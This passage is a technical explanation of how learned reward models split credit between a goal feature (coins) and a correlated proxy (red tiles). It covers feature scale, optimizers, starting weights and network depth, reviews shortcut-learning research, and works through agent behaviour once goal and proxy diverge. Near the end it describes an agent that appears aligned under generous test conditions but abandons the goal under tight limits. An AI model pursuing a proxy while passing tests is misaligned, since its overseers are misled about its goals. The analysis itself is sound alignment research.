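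When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the proxy even when it was less predictive, and in one illustrated case the bias was 0.53. Bias also increased with the depth of the network. In an image version, the two features were the colors of a circle and a square, and a feature was amplified by making its shape cover more area. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, relied more on the color of the larger shape. When the proxy was four times as available, the classifier relied more on it even if it was less predictive.

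Hermann and colleagues also tested photographs of birds against backgrounds of land or water. Networks relied on the background more than its predictivity warranted. Shrinking the background or removing its color improved their accuracy on birds whose background did not match their habitat, which suggests that both area and color contribute to availability.

Two of their results seem to conflict with the scale formula. They found linear models relatively unbiased in experiments, and they proved that a linear network has no availability bias by their measure. In the experiments, the two features often disagreed, so the data determined the weights, and a model can offset the amplification of a feature by giving it a smaller weight. The proof, however, covers a limit in which the noise vanishes and the features become perfectly correlated. In that limit, their formula for the function that a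 linear network learns weights each feature by the square of its amplification, just as the scale formula does. Their measure of bias is still zero because it measures only whether the shape of the learned function changes when the feature values used to compute its output are rescaled, and a linear network in this limit can learn only one shape.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, extended the idea to real datasets. They use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes a network's output on another. A network learns patterns fastest when they align with the kernel's largest components, and Lim and colleagues define availability as the degree of this alignment. They added a patch to the corner of images of handwritten digits, and its availability rose as they enlarged it from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels. On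 the bird photographs and a set of celebrity faces, the proxy was more available than the true label but less predictive. However, they identified the proxy by inspecting a trained network's predictions, so the result on birds and faces does not show that availability can predict a network's preference in advance.

In their linear analysis, however, a feature with larger values is learned faster but ends up with a smaller weight. In the table of scales above, w_p likewise falls from 0.5 to 0.3 as s rises from 1 to 3.

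### Ease of extraction

A feature can also be available because it takes little computation to extract. Detecting a red tile takes only a single pixel, while recognizing a coin may require combining many. The linear reward model has no direct counterpart to this, because it receives both features already computed.

An experiment with perfectly correlated features suggests that the effect can be extreme. In 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues joined pairs of images so that each example in one class contained a handwritten 0 and a photograph of a car, and each example in the other contained a 1 and a truck. Either half was enough to determine the class. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that every network they trained relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change its predictions. But the 2026 work also reanalyzes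 the task, treating a trained network's top-ranked components as its most important features, and finds that networks generally do respond to the photograph.

These two findings may be compatible. If the digit contributes 90% of a linear score and the photograph 10%, the digit decides the class whenever the two conflict. A test that records only the predicted class therefore gives the same result whether the photograph's share is 10% or zero.

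*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trade simplicity against predictivity. It treats training as if it were a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A description's length is the number of bits needed to specify a rule plus the number needed to correct the rule's errors. The number of correction bits grows with the number of examples. Suppose a rule based on the proxy is 1,000 bits shorter than one based on the goal but needs an extra 0.1 bits of correction per example. The proxy then gives the shorter description up to 10,000 examples, and the goal does after that. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on colored images of digits, where color was the simple proxy and shape was the goal. The features that networks relied on changed with the amount of data as the theory predicted.

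Under perfect correlation, the proxy makes no more errors than the goal, so this theory implies that the learner selects the simpler rule at every sample size and puts all the weight on one feature. The minimum-norm solution, in contrast, always gives the goal some weight.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyze a two-layer network whose goal is to detect whether two inputs differ, which determines the correct label. The proxy is a third input that usually matches the label and is easier to use because its relation to the label is linear. They prove that the network learns the proxy first and exponentially fast, and that this then suppresses learning of the goal. When the fraction of examples in which the goal and proxy disagree shrinks toward zero as the input grows, accuracy on those examples also tends to zero.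 This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the goal without the proxy.

A network can still learn the goal if the goal and proxy disagree often enough. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained two-layer networks on a constant supply of new examples and found that the networks took longer to learn the goal when the proxy was simpler. Even when the goal and proxy agreed in 99% of examples, the networks eventually learned the goal perfectly. They also retained the proxy, largely in a separate set of neurons.

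Ease of extraction depends on the network as well as the feature. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, built features from strings of bits, where the label depends on whether a hidden half of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Longer strings make the feature harder to learn. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, coped better with noisy features but struggled to learn complex ones, even when those were highly predictive. Simpler fully connected networks showed the opposite pattern. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so architecture may not explain the whole difference. Paren also lists several competing definitions of a "simple" feature, including ones based on the number of linear pieces in a decision boundary, frequency, and the length of the shortest program. Researchers therefore have no agreed quantity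 that they could measure in advance and substitute for s in the formula.

*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that networks often came to rely on texture when it was highly predictive early in training, but did so less when the same texture was just as visible but less predictive. Visibility alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make a network rely on a feature.

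### Reliance on a proxy when the goal suffices

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that even a linear model with a perfectly predictive goal feature can rely on an imperfect proxy if the proxy's scale is larger. In their experiment, the label is +1 or −1. One input always equals the label. Another matches the label's sign in 90% of examples but is ten times as large, and 298 other inputs contain random noise. They trained the model on 1,000 examples with the logistic loss and tested it on data in which the proxy matched the label's sign only 10% of the time.

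The model classified every training example correctly but got less than 40% of the test examples right, even after 50,000 passes through the data. It would have scored 100% on both sets by using only the goal feature.

The model relies on the proxy because training favors a large margin relative to the length of the weights. A margin of 1 requires a weight of 1 on the goal feature but only 0.1 on the proxy, so using the proxy adds a hundredth as much to the squared length of the weights. The proxy is wrong in 10% of examples, but the model can memorize the labels of these examples from the particular values of their noise inputs. Puli and colleagues prove that if the proxy is large enough, there are enough noise inputs and the exceptions are few enough, the maximum-margin solution depends more on the proxy than on the goal. This can happen even when there are fewer weights than training examples,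 as in their experiment.

If the proxy had matched the label in every example, the scale formula with s = 10 would give the goal a share of 1/101, or about 1%. The paper's result shows that a large scale can still matter when a tenth of the examples contradict the proxy.

As a remedy, Puli and colleagues changed the loss to penalize margins that are too large as well as too small, which pushes all margins toward the same value. In their linear task, with more examples than inputs, margins can be equal only if the model uses the goal feature alone. On the bird photographs, the modified losses raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, depending on the loss. With perfect correlation, however, this change would not make the model favor the goal feature. If every comparison is between rooms that differ by one coin, all the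 weights on the line w_g + s w_p = 1 already give equal margins.

Lim and colleagues dispute that the preference for large margins is the whole explanation. They prove that, for a linear network, a very strong version of one of these penalties leads to the same decision boundary as the squared error, which in their setting still leans toward the proxy. Their assumptions differ from those of Puli and colleagues, who assume a noise-free goal feature that a model can use to reach exactly equal margins. The examples that Lim and colleagues analyze vary too much within each group for any linear model to do so.

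### Ridge strength, covariance and width

Bombari and Mondelli's theory relates scale, correlation and the ridge penalty when the goal and the proxy each consist of many numbers, such as the pixels of an object and of its background. The label depends only on the object and noise. To measure reliance on the background, they replace the object with an unrelated one, keep the background, and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label. This covariance, C, is zero if the model's output doesn't depend on the background.

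They derive a formula for C that holds with high probability when the number of examples and the number of inputs are both large. It depends on the covariances of the features, on the true weights and on an effective penalty τ, which is somewhat larger than λ and approaches it as the number of examples per input grows. For a single goal feature with variance 1 and a single proxy with variance s² and correlation α with the goal, the formula becomes

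C = τ α² s² / [(1 + τ)(s² + τ) − α² s²].

Setting α = 1 gives C = s²/(1 + s² + τ). As τ shrinks toward zero, this approaches s²/(1 + s²), which is the proxy's share under perfect correlation. If α is below 1, C instead approaches zero. With s = 1, the formula gives these values:

| Effective penalty τ | C at correlation 0.9 | C at correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
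| 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

At a correlation of 0.9, reliance first rises with the penalty and then falls. With a weak penalty, the data determine the weights, and a very strong penalty shrinks the whole output. A moderate penalty shifts some weight to the proxy because this reduces the sum of squared weights while barely worsening the fit. At the same correlation, with τ = 0.1, raising the scale s from 0.5 to 3 raises C from 0.11 to 0.27.

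For features with many components, Bombari and Mondelli prove upper bounds on C that depend on counterparts of s² and 1 − α². The counterpart of s² is the largest variance of the proxy in any direction. This variance is high when the background follows a simple pattern, such as a uniform blue, because most of the variation between images then lies along a few directions. The counterpart of 1 − α² is the variance that remains in the proxy once the goal is known. The bound loosens as this remaining variance shrinks. Under perfect correlation, the remaining variance is zero and the bound no longer limits C.

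Designers usually choose a ridge penalty by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out data from the same source as the training data. This makes the model rely more on the proxy. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough data and uncorrelated goal components of equal variance, the chosen penalty lies in a range where C is positive and rises with the penalty. The proxy reduces error on such data because it carries some information about a goal that the model has measured imperfectly.

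They also study over-parameterization, meaning more trainable weights than examples. Their model passes the input through a very wide layer of neurons with random, fixed weights and trains only the final layer. They prove that its predictions match those of ordinary linear regression with a ridge penalty of

2d(μ̃²/n + λ/p)/μ₁²,

where each of the two features has d components, n is the number of examples, p is the number of neurons, and μ₁² and μ̃² measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the neurons' response. The first term is positive even when λ = 0, so the wide model behaves as if it had a penalty that nobody added. With 400 components per feature and 2,000 examples, a common type of neuron (tanh) gave an effective penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the proxy. A more nearly linear type gave about 0.005 and almost none.

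Their image experiments agree with the theory. In one, handwritten zeros were usually colored blue and ones red. Linear regression's reliance on color was near zero when the penalty λ was very small, rose until λ was about 10, and then declined. A two-layer neural network relied substantially on color even with almost no penalty, as the result on wide models would suggest.

In another experiment, researchers trained models to distinguish boats from trucks in 10,000 small photographs. They treated the central 22 × 22 pixels as the goal and the surrounding border as the proxy. Adding random noise to the border spread its variance over more directions and made its pattern harder to learn. As the noise increased, both linear regression and the wide random model relied less on the border, and their error rose on test photographs with the same level of noise. A clearly patterned border helps predict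 the label as long as boats and trucks keep their usual surroundings.

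## How the optimizer and the starting weights change the division

The scale formula gives the division for the minimum-norm solution, but training reaches that solution only under certain conditions. In the coin rooms, every pair of weights on the line w_g + s w_p = 1 has zero error, so training ends where it first reaches the line. That point depends on the starting weights and on the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the weights at each step. Researchers call an optimizer's tendency to reach one fit rather than another, without any explicit penalty, its implicit bias.

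### Gradient descent

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how quickly the error falls as that weight rises. Let f = (1, s) be the features of one coin on its tile, and let δ = 1 − w_g − s w_p be the part of the coin's score that the model does not yet predict. If the loss is δ²/2, a step of size η changes the weights by

Δw_g = η δ
Δw_p = η δ s.

Every step is therefore a multiple of f. Rooms with several coins change a step's length but not its direction. If the weights start at zero, they stay a multiple of (1, s), and the only multiple on the line is (1, s)/(1 + s²), the minimum-norm solution.

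Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, extend this argument to any linear model trained with the squared error. Each gradient is a sum of multiples of the training examples, so gradient descent that starts from zero stays in their span. If training converges to an exact fit, the final weights do not depend on the step size or on which examples each step uses.

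If the weights start at w₀ instead, they move from there in the direction of f until they meet the line, at

w₀ + (1 − w₀ · f) f/|f|²,

where |f|² = 1 + s² and 1 − w₀ · f is the initial value of δ. Suppose s = 1 and earlier training has left the model with a weight of 0.6 on tiles and none on coins. With a step size of 0.25, each step halves δ:

| Step | w_g | w_p | Predicted score for a coin on a tile |
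|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.775 | 0.95 |
| Limit | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

The tile already accounted for 0.6 of the score at the start, and the two features split the remaining 0.4 equally, so the coin ends with 20% of the reward, compared with 50% from a start at zero. The tile's weight stays 0.6 above the coin's throughout training. For other scales, s w_g − w_p stays constant, which is the position of the weights along the unconstrained direction.

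The endpoint is the point on the line nearest the start. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, prove that this holds for any linear model with a single layer of weights. A model that starts at (0, 1) is already on the line, so δ is zero and the coin's weight never changes. A model that starts at (0, 1.5) predicts too high a score, so training lowers both weights, to (−0.25, 1.25). The model now gives coins a negative value even though every coin in training earned a positive score. Small random starting weights have little effect, so a model that starts at (0.01, −0.01) ends at (0.51, 0.49).

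### Forgetting the start

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, gradually removes the influence of the starting weights. For gradient descent, it has the same effect as a ridge penalty. Fitting the data never changes s w_g − w_p, so weight decay shrinks this quantity toward zero, and the weights approach the ridge solution.

The weights drift toward equality much more slowly than the prediction error falls. With s = 1, a step size of 0.01 and a penalty of λ = 0.01, the error halves about every 34 steps, while the difference between the two weights halves about every 6,900. Starting from (0, 0.6), the weights come close to (0.2, 0.8) within a few hundred steps, then reach about (0.35, 0.65) after 7,000 steps and (0.49, 0.51) after 35,000. A designer who stops training once the error levels off therefore gets a model that still depends heavily on its starting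 weights.

Training on comparisons can also remove the influence of the starting weights without weight decay. If raters always pick the room with more coins, the combined weight grows without limit, so the 0.6 difference between the weights becomes small relative to their sum. Gunasekar and colleagues note that the effect of the starting weights persists under squared error, whereas under the logistic loss the weights converge to the same direction from any start.

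This convergence can take impractically long, because the combined weight grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps. In the example, the coin's share reaches 45% when the combined weight is 6 and 49% when it is 30. Reaching 49% takes more than ten billion times as many steps as reaching 45%.

### Sign descent and Adam

Most large neural networks are trained with Adam or a variant of it rather than plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average of the size of each weight's past gradients and divides that weight's step by it, so weights with large and small gradients move at similar speeds. Theorists often study a simpler method, sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient to choose the direction.

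In the coin rooms, both gradients always have the same sign, so sign descent from zero keeps the two weights equal. They meet the line when

w_g = w_p = 1/(1 + s).

The coin's share of the reward is 1/(1 + s) and the tile's is s/(1 + s). At s = 3, the tile gets 75%, compared with 90% under gradient descent.

Adam gives the same result if we ignore the small constant it adds to avoid division by zero. The tile's gradient and the running average of its size are both always s times the coin's, so s cancels when Adam divides by that average. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) proves a more general version for Adam and two related methods, AdaGrad and RMSProp. If weights of equal size, each with the same sign as its feature's overall correlation with the label, can fit the data, all three methods reach such weights when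 they start from zero. The coin rooms meet this condition for every s.

Sign descent removes only one of the two effects of scale. The tile's weight no longer grows s times as fast, but it still multiplies a feature that is s times as large. The same result comes from choosing the fit whose largest absolute weight is as small as possible. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) prove that sign descent reaches this fit for a single training input when it starts from zero and takes shrinking steps. At s = 3, the largest weight is 0.25, compared with 0.3 in the minimum-norm solution.

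Starting weights also matter under sign descent, because it adds the same amount to both weights and so preserves their difference, w_g − w_p. Only weight decay can shrink this difference. Practitioners usually apply weight decay through AdamW, which keeps it separate from Adam's rescaled gradient. Xie and Li (2024) prove in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that AdamW can converge only to points that satisfy the first-order conditions for minimizing the loss under a limit on the largest absolute weight.

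That theorem does not determine how the weight is divided in the coin rooms. Each step of sign descent with decay strength λ adds at most η to a weight and removes ηλ times its size, so the limit on a weight's size is 1/λ. With λ = 0.1 the limit is 10, and any exact fit with both weights below 10 satisfies the theorem's conditions. The calculation for sign descent gives a specific division, because the decay slowly makes the two weights equal, at 1/(1 + s).

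### Coordinate descent and Muon

Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step. When s > 1, that is always the tile's weight, so the coin's weight stays at zero and training ends at (0, 1/s). This fit also has the smallest sum of absolute weights, because a unit of weight on the tile adds s to the predicted score, while a unit on the coin adds only 1. When s < 1, the coin gets all the weight. When s = 1, the two gradients tie and the result depends on how the algorithm breaks the tie, much as it did for the lasso.

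| Scale s | Goal's share, gradient descent | Goal's share, sign descent or Adam | Goal's share, coordinate descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 67% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | depends on tie-breaking |
| 2 | 20% | 33% | 0% |
| 3 | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| 10 | 1% | 9% | 0% |

Adam gives the smaller feature a larger share of the weight than gradient descent does. This helps the designer when the goal is the smaller feature and hurts when the proxy is smaller.

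All three optimizers are forms of steepest descent, which takes the step that reduces the loss fastest for a given step length. They measure that length differently. Gradient descent uses Euclidean length, sign descent uses the largest change in any weight, and coordinate descent uses the sum of the absolute changes. In the coin rooms, each optimizer starting from zero reaches the fit with the smallest norm, measured the same way as its steps, because every gradient points along the same line and the direction of the steps never changes.

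Gunasekar and colleagues show that the rule does not always hold. Their counterexample has three features and two training examples that are not multiples of each other. Under squared error, steepest descent in one common norm ends at a point that depends on the step size, and even with infinitesimal steps it does not reach the minimum-norm fit. Under the exponential loss, which resembles the logistic loss, they prove that sufficiently small steps do lead to the maximum-margin solution for the chosen norm. The formulas for the coin rooms therefore describe a special case in which the theory is unusually simple.

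Muon, an optimizer that some developers of large language models have recently adopted, breaks each update to a matrix of weights into independent directions and rescales them to equal strength. A linear reward model has a single row of weights, so its update has only one direction, and the rescaling just sets the length of the step to 1. Muon therefore follows the same path as gradient descent and gives the coin 1/(1 + s²). Qu and colleagues prove this for a single training input. However, Muon's users typically use Adam for parameters that are not matrices, so they may also use it for a reward model's single row of weights.

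### Two layers of weights

A neural network passes its input through several layers of weights, and even without any nonlinearity this changes the division. In the simplest example, the model multiplies each feature by the same number twice, so that

w_g = u_g² and w_p = u_p².

The predicted reward is still w_g g + w_p p, but gradient descent now adjusts u_g and u_p. By the chain rule, the gradient for each u is 2u times the gradient for the corresponding w. With very small steps, w_g grows at the rate 4δ w_g and w_p at the rate 4δ s w_p.

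Growth is thus proportional to current size, as with compound interest, and the tile's rate is s times the coin's. If both weights start at a small value e, the logarithm of w_p/e is always s times the logarithm of w_g/e, which gives

w_g = e (w_p/e)^(1/s).

With s = 2, by the time the tile's weight has grown a millionfold, the coin's has grown only a thousandfold. Combining the formula with w_g + 2w_p = 1 gives the endpoint:

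| Starting value e of both weights | Final w_g | Final w_p | Goal's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 0.068 | 0.466 | 7% |
| 0.0001 | 0.007 | 0.496 | 0.7% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0007 | 0.4996 | 0.07% |

A one-layer model gives the coin 20% of the reward from any small starting weights. In the two-layer model, smaller starting weights bring the result closer to that of coordinate descent, which gives all of the reward to the larger feature. The two-layer model is also more sensitive to small differences in scale. At s = 1.1 and e = 10⁻⁶, it gives the coin about 21% of the reward, compared with 45% in the one-layer model.

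When s = 1, the two weights grow at the same rate, so their ratio stays constant. If the coin's weight starts at 0.000001 and the tile's at 0.000003, they end at 0.25 and 0.75. In a one-layer model, starting weights this small would have no visible effect. Weight decay on the u's doesn't change the ratio either, since it shrinks both by the same fraction. A ridge penalty on the u's is proportional to u_g² + u_p², which equals w_g + w_p, so it is a lasso penalty on the w's.

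Bartolomaeus and Rauhut study such models with any number of layers. They prove that gradient descent with realistic step sizes reaches the weights that the idealized calculation predicts from slightly different starting weights, and that the bound on this difference is proportional to the largest step size. More layers make the effect stronger. With three layers (w = u³), starting weights of 10⁻⁶ and s = 2, the coin's weight ends at about 0.000008.

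Momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, can also change the endpoint. Gunasekar and colleagues give an example with features (1, 2), a target of 1 and starting weights of (1, 1), as in the first row of the table. They use mirror descent, a generalization of gradient descent that here matches the two-layer model in the limit of small steps. They show that applying momentum directly to the weights can lead to other points on the line. In the one-layer model started from zero, momentum does not change the endpoint.

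The two-layer calculation is a simple case of gradient starvation (Pezeshki et al., 2021), in which a network that reduces its loss by using one set of features also shrinks the gradient for learning others. In the coin rooms, every step for the coin's weight is proportional to δ, the unexplained part of the score. The tile's weight brings δ to zero while the coin's weight is still tiny, and the coin's weight then receives no more gradient. In a one-layer model the effect is only partial, because the coin's weight grows at a fixed fraction of the tile's rate, however small the coin's weight is.

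### Overshadowing and blocking

Psychologists studying how animals learn arrived at the same arithmetic. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how an animal comes to expect an outcome, such as food or a shock, after a cue, such as a light or a tone. On each trial, the strength of every cue present changes in proportion to its salience (how noticeable it is) times the difference between the actual outcome and the outcome that all the cues together predict.

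That difference corresponds to δ, and a cue's strength corresponds to its contribution to the reward, which is w_g for the coin and s w_p for the tile. A gradient step changes the coin's contribution by ηδ and the tile's by ηδs², so gradient descent follows the Rescorla–Wagner rule with saliences of 1 and s². Sign descent changes the two contributions in the ratio 1 to s instead of 1 to s².

The rule accounts for overshadowing, in which an animal that learns about two cues together responds less to each than if it had learned about that cue alone. The reduction is larger for the less salient cue. The cues' final strengths are proportional to their saliences, so the rule gives the scale formula for the coin and the tile.

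Blocking corresponds to a start that already favors the tile. In an experiment by Leon Kamin, rats first learned that a noise predicted a shock, then were given the noise and a light together before the same shock. When Kamin later presented the light alone, these rats feared it much less than rats that had skipped the first stage. According to the rule, the noise already predicted the shock, so there was no error left to drive learning about the light. Similarly, a model that starts at (0, 1) learns nothing about coins, and one that starts at (0, 0.6) gives them a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5.

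The rule also predicts that raising the score when coins first appear will reduce blocking. If a model starts at (0, 1) and the score for a coin on a tile rises from 1 to 2, there is an error of 1 to divide between the two weights. With s = 1, the model ends at (0.5, 1.5), and the coin's share rises from zero to 25%.

### Experiments with neural networks

Experiments disagree about whether Adam makes a network more or less reliant on spurious features, and the table of shares may explain why. Wilson and colleagues argued that adaptive methods such as Adam give such features too much influence. In their constructed example, one feature always equals the label, which is +1 or −1, and two features are always 1. Each training example also has one or five features that appear in no other example. Adaptive methods give all the features weights of equal size, so on new data the two constant features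 together outweigh the useful one, and the model labels everything positive. Gradient descent gives the useful feature more weight because that feature is informative in every example, and it makes no errors as long as positive training examples are more than a third as common as negative ones.

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random subset of the examples. In one experiment, every training image of a handwritten 0 had a red patch in the corner, and every training image of a 1 or a 2 had a green one. The researchers swapped the patch colors for the test. A two-layer network classified 66.6% of the test images by their digit when trained with SGD, and 86% when trained with Adam.

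The researchers also trained larger networks on images that joined a digit to a photograph of a car or truck, like those of Harshay Shah and colleagues. The vehicle was the goal and the digit was the proxy. The vehicle always matched the label, while the digit matched it in either 95% or 99% of examples. The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, which is a network's accuracy on the combination of digit and vehicle it handled worst. They did the same on four standard datasets in which the proxies include backgrounds, gender and negation words.

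| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, SGD | Worst-group accuracy, Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digit and vehicle, 95% correlation | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Digit and vehicle, 99% correlation | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Birds and backgrounds | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| Celebrity faces | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| Sentence pairs | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| Online comments | 43.7% | 69.6% |

The evidence that Adam reduces reliance on the proxy is uneven. On birds and faces, the differences between optimizers are smaller than the variation between runs. On the online comments, Adam also raised average accuracy across groups from 73% to 84%, so part of its advantage may come from better training overall rather than less reliance on the proxy. On the joined images, Adam's advantage almost disappeared when the correlation rose from 95% to 99%.

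The networks still represented some information about the photographs. When Vasudeva and colleagues retrained only the last layer on balanced examples, worst-group accuracy at 95% correlation rose to 71% for SGD and 85% for Adam. At 99% correlation, it rose to 60% for SGD and 71% for Adam. The last layer's weights therefore caused much of the reliance on the digit.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found that whether SGD or Muon does better depends on the strength of the proxy. They brightened one pixel in each image of a handwritten digit, at a location that identified the digit, so the pixel and the digit's shape were both fully predictive. They then tested each network on images without the brightened pixel and recorded the best accuracy it reached over the course of training. SGD did better than Muon when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better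 when it was bright. Adam did worse than SGD in some of these tests, contrary to the pattern Vasudeva and colleagues reported.

This reversal matches the linear calculation for Adam, with the pixel's brightness in the role of s. An optimizer that evens out the weights strengthens whichever feature is weaker, so it increases reliance on the proxy when the pixel is faint and on the goal when the pixel is bright. The same reasoning can reconcile the results of Wilson and colleagues, whose useful feature had the strongest signal, with those of Vasudeva and colleagues, whose proxies were easier to learn than the goals.

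The linear theory does not explain why Muon behaves this way, because for a single row of weights, Muon divides the reward exactly as gradient descent does. In a network, Muon acts on matrices whose updates have many directions, and it strengthens the weak ones. Dragutinović and colleagues show that in two-layer linear networks with small starting weights, gradient descent learns the strongest pattern first, while a simplified Muon learns all patterns at the same speed. In their main experiment, the network trained with SGD ended up relying more on the digit, and the one trained with Muon more on the pixel.

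The coin model cannot produce such a switch when the weights start at zero. Gradient descent, sign descent and coordinate descent all give more than half of the reward to the tile when s > 1 and to the coin when s < 1. The choice of optimizer changes only how large that share is. If every image had the same s, a test that put digit and patch in conflict would therefore give the same result for SGD and Adam. The gap between 66.6% and 86% has to come from something the coin model leaves out, such as differences between images or nonlinear features that only one optimizer learns.

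Vasudeva and colleagues give a theoretical example of the second possibility. They prove that when a two-layer nonlinear network is trained to separate three clusters of points, gradient descent finds a straight boundary based on one feature, while sign descent finds a bent boundary that uses two. The proof assumes unlimited data and a simplified loss. In one of their experiments, with a proxy that matched the label 90% of the time, networks trained with Adam learned the proxy early and then largely stopped representing it. A linear model under perfect correlation never does this, because its weights stop changing once they fit the data.

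Starting weights are harder to study in networks than in the coin model, because a pretrained network has no single number like the 0.6 on tiles. Qu and colleagues found that the optimizer used in pretraining affects later training. They pretrained two language models with 561 million parameters, one with Adam and one with Muon, and then trained both further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each model predicted the new text best when it kept its pretraining optimizer. Switching the Muon model to Adam raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 3%, and switching the Adam model to Muon raised it by about 1%. The experiment shows that the start and the optimizer interact, but not which features benefit, because it measured overall prediction rather than reliance on a proxy.

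## What the agent pursues once goal and proxy separate

Suppose training has set the coin's share of the reward to a, whether through the scale of the features, the optimizer or the starting weights. The agent then enters rooms that contain empty red tiles and coins on bare floor. A coin on bare floor gives it a reward of a, an empty tile of the usual size gives 1 − a, and a coin on its tile still gives 1. Assume the agent plans perfectly and maximizes the learned reward.

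The shares set only the relative value of tiles and coins. One tile is worth (1 − a)/a coins, or nine coins when a = 0.1. The agent's behavior also depends on what it has to give up in each room to get a coin or a tile, so an agent with a = 0.1 usually doesn't spend about a tenth of its time on coins.

### One object or the other

Take a room with one bare coin and one empty tile, where the episode ends as soon as the agent reaches either. Reinforcement learning usually discounts delayed rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95, each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.95. If the coin is d_g steps away and the tile d_p steps away, the agent goes to the coin when

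a × 0.95^(d_g) > (1 − a) × 0.95^(d_p).

Taking logarithms shows that the agent goes for the coin only if the coin is more than ln((1 − a)/a)/ln(1/0.95) steps nearer than the tile. For a = 0.1, this threshold is 2.197/0.0513, or 42.8, so the coin must be at least 43 steps nearer.

| Coin's share a | When the agent takes the coin |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | at least 90 steps nearer than the tile |
| 0.1 | at least 43 steps nearer |
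| 0.3 | at least 17 steps nearer |
| 0.4 | at least 8 steps nearer |
| 0.5 | whenever it is nearer |
| 0.9 | up to 42 steps farther away |

In a room where no two points are more than 42 steps apart, an agent with a = 0.1 never chooses the coin, so it behaves exactly like an agent that gives coins no value. How much nearer the coin must be for the agent to choose it also depends on the discount factor. With a = 0.1, the coin must be 219 steps nearer if the factor is 0.99, but only 10 steps nearer if it is 0.8. Two agents with the same learned reward can therefore behave quite differently if one discounts more heavily.

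Trained agents sometimes seem to weigh distance in this way. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes a network's behavior as spatial tradeoffs between reaching a piece of cheese and reaching the corner where the cheese used to be. Trained agents can also fail to reach any object, and Brown and Young include this outcome in their model of choices. The linear model never predicts this outcome when both shares are positive, because doing nothing earns zero.

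### Both objects

If the episode continues after the first object, the agent collects both the coin and the tile, as long as both shares are positive. The shares affect only the order. When the two objects are equally far away, an agent with a = 0.1 gets the tile first. A designer who counts coins at the end of the episode will give this agent a perfect score.

The result changes when time is short. Suppose a room has ten bare coins and ten empty tiles, each object takes equally long to collect, and there is no discounting.

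| Objects the agent has time for | Coins collected, a = 0.1 | Coins collected, a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 |

Any share below 0.5 gives the same numbers as 0.1. An agent can therefore look aligned in a test with plenty of time even if it would leave every coin behind under a tighter time limit.

### Dividing a fixed effort

An agent may also have to divide a fixed amount of effort between the two features. Let x be the fraction it spends on coins. If returns are linear, so that twice the effort brings twice the coins or tiles, its reward is

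a x + (1 − a)(1 − x).

Each additional unit of effort on coins changes the reward by 2a − 1, however much effort the agent already puts into them. The agent therefore puts all its effort into tiles when a is below 0.5 and all of it into coins when a is above 0.5.

Returns often diminish, for example because the agent collects the easiest coins first. If they grow with the square root of effort, the reward is

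a √x + (1 − a) √(1 − x).

At the best division, moving a little effort from one feature to the other brings no gain, so a/√x = (1 − a)/√(1 − x). Squaring both sides and solving for x gives

x = a²/(a² + (1 − a)²).

For a = 0.1, this is 0.01/0.82, or about 1.2%. The agent still gets about 11% of the coins it could collect with its full effort, because the first coins are the easiest to collect.

More generally, if returns grow as effort to the power b, with b between 0 and 1, the ratio of effort on coins to effort on tiles is the ratio of their shares, a/(1 − a), raised to the power 1/(1 − b). This exponent is 2 for the square root (b = 0.5) and 10 for b = 0.9. As b approaches zero, returns become logarithmic, so each doubling of effort adds the same amount.

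| Coin's share a | Effort on coins, linear returns | b = 0.9 | Square root | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | under 0.001% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0.02% | 15.5% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 1.7% | 30.8% | 40% |
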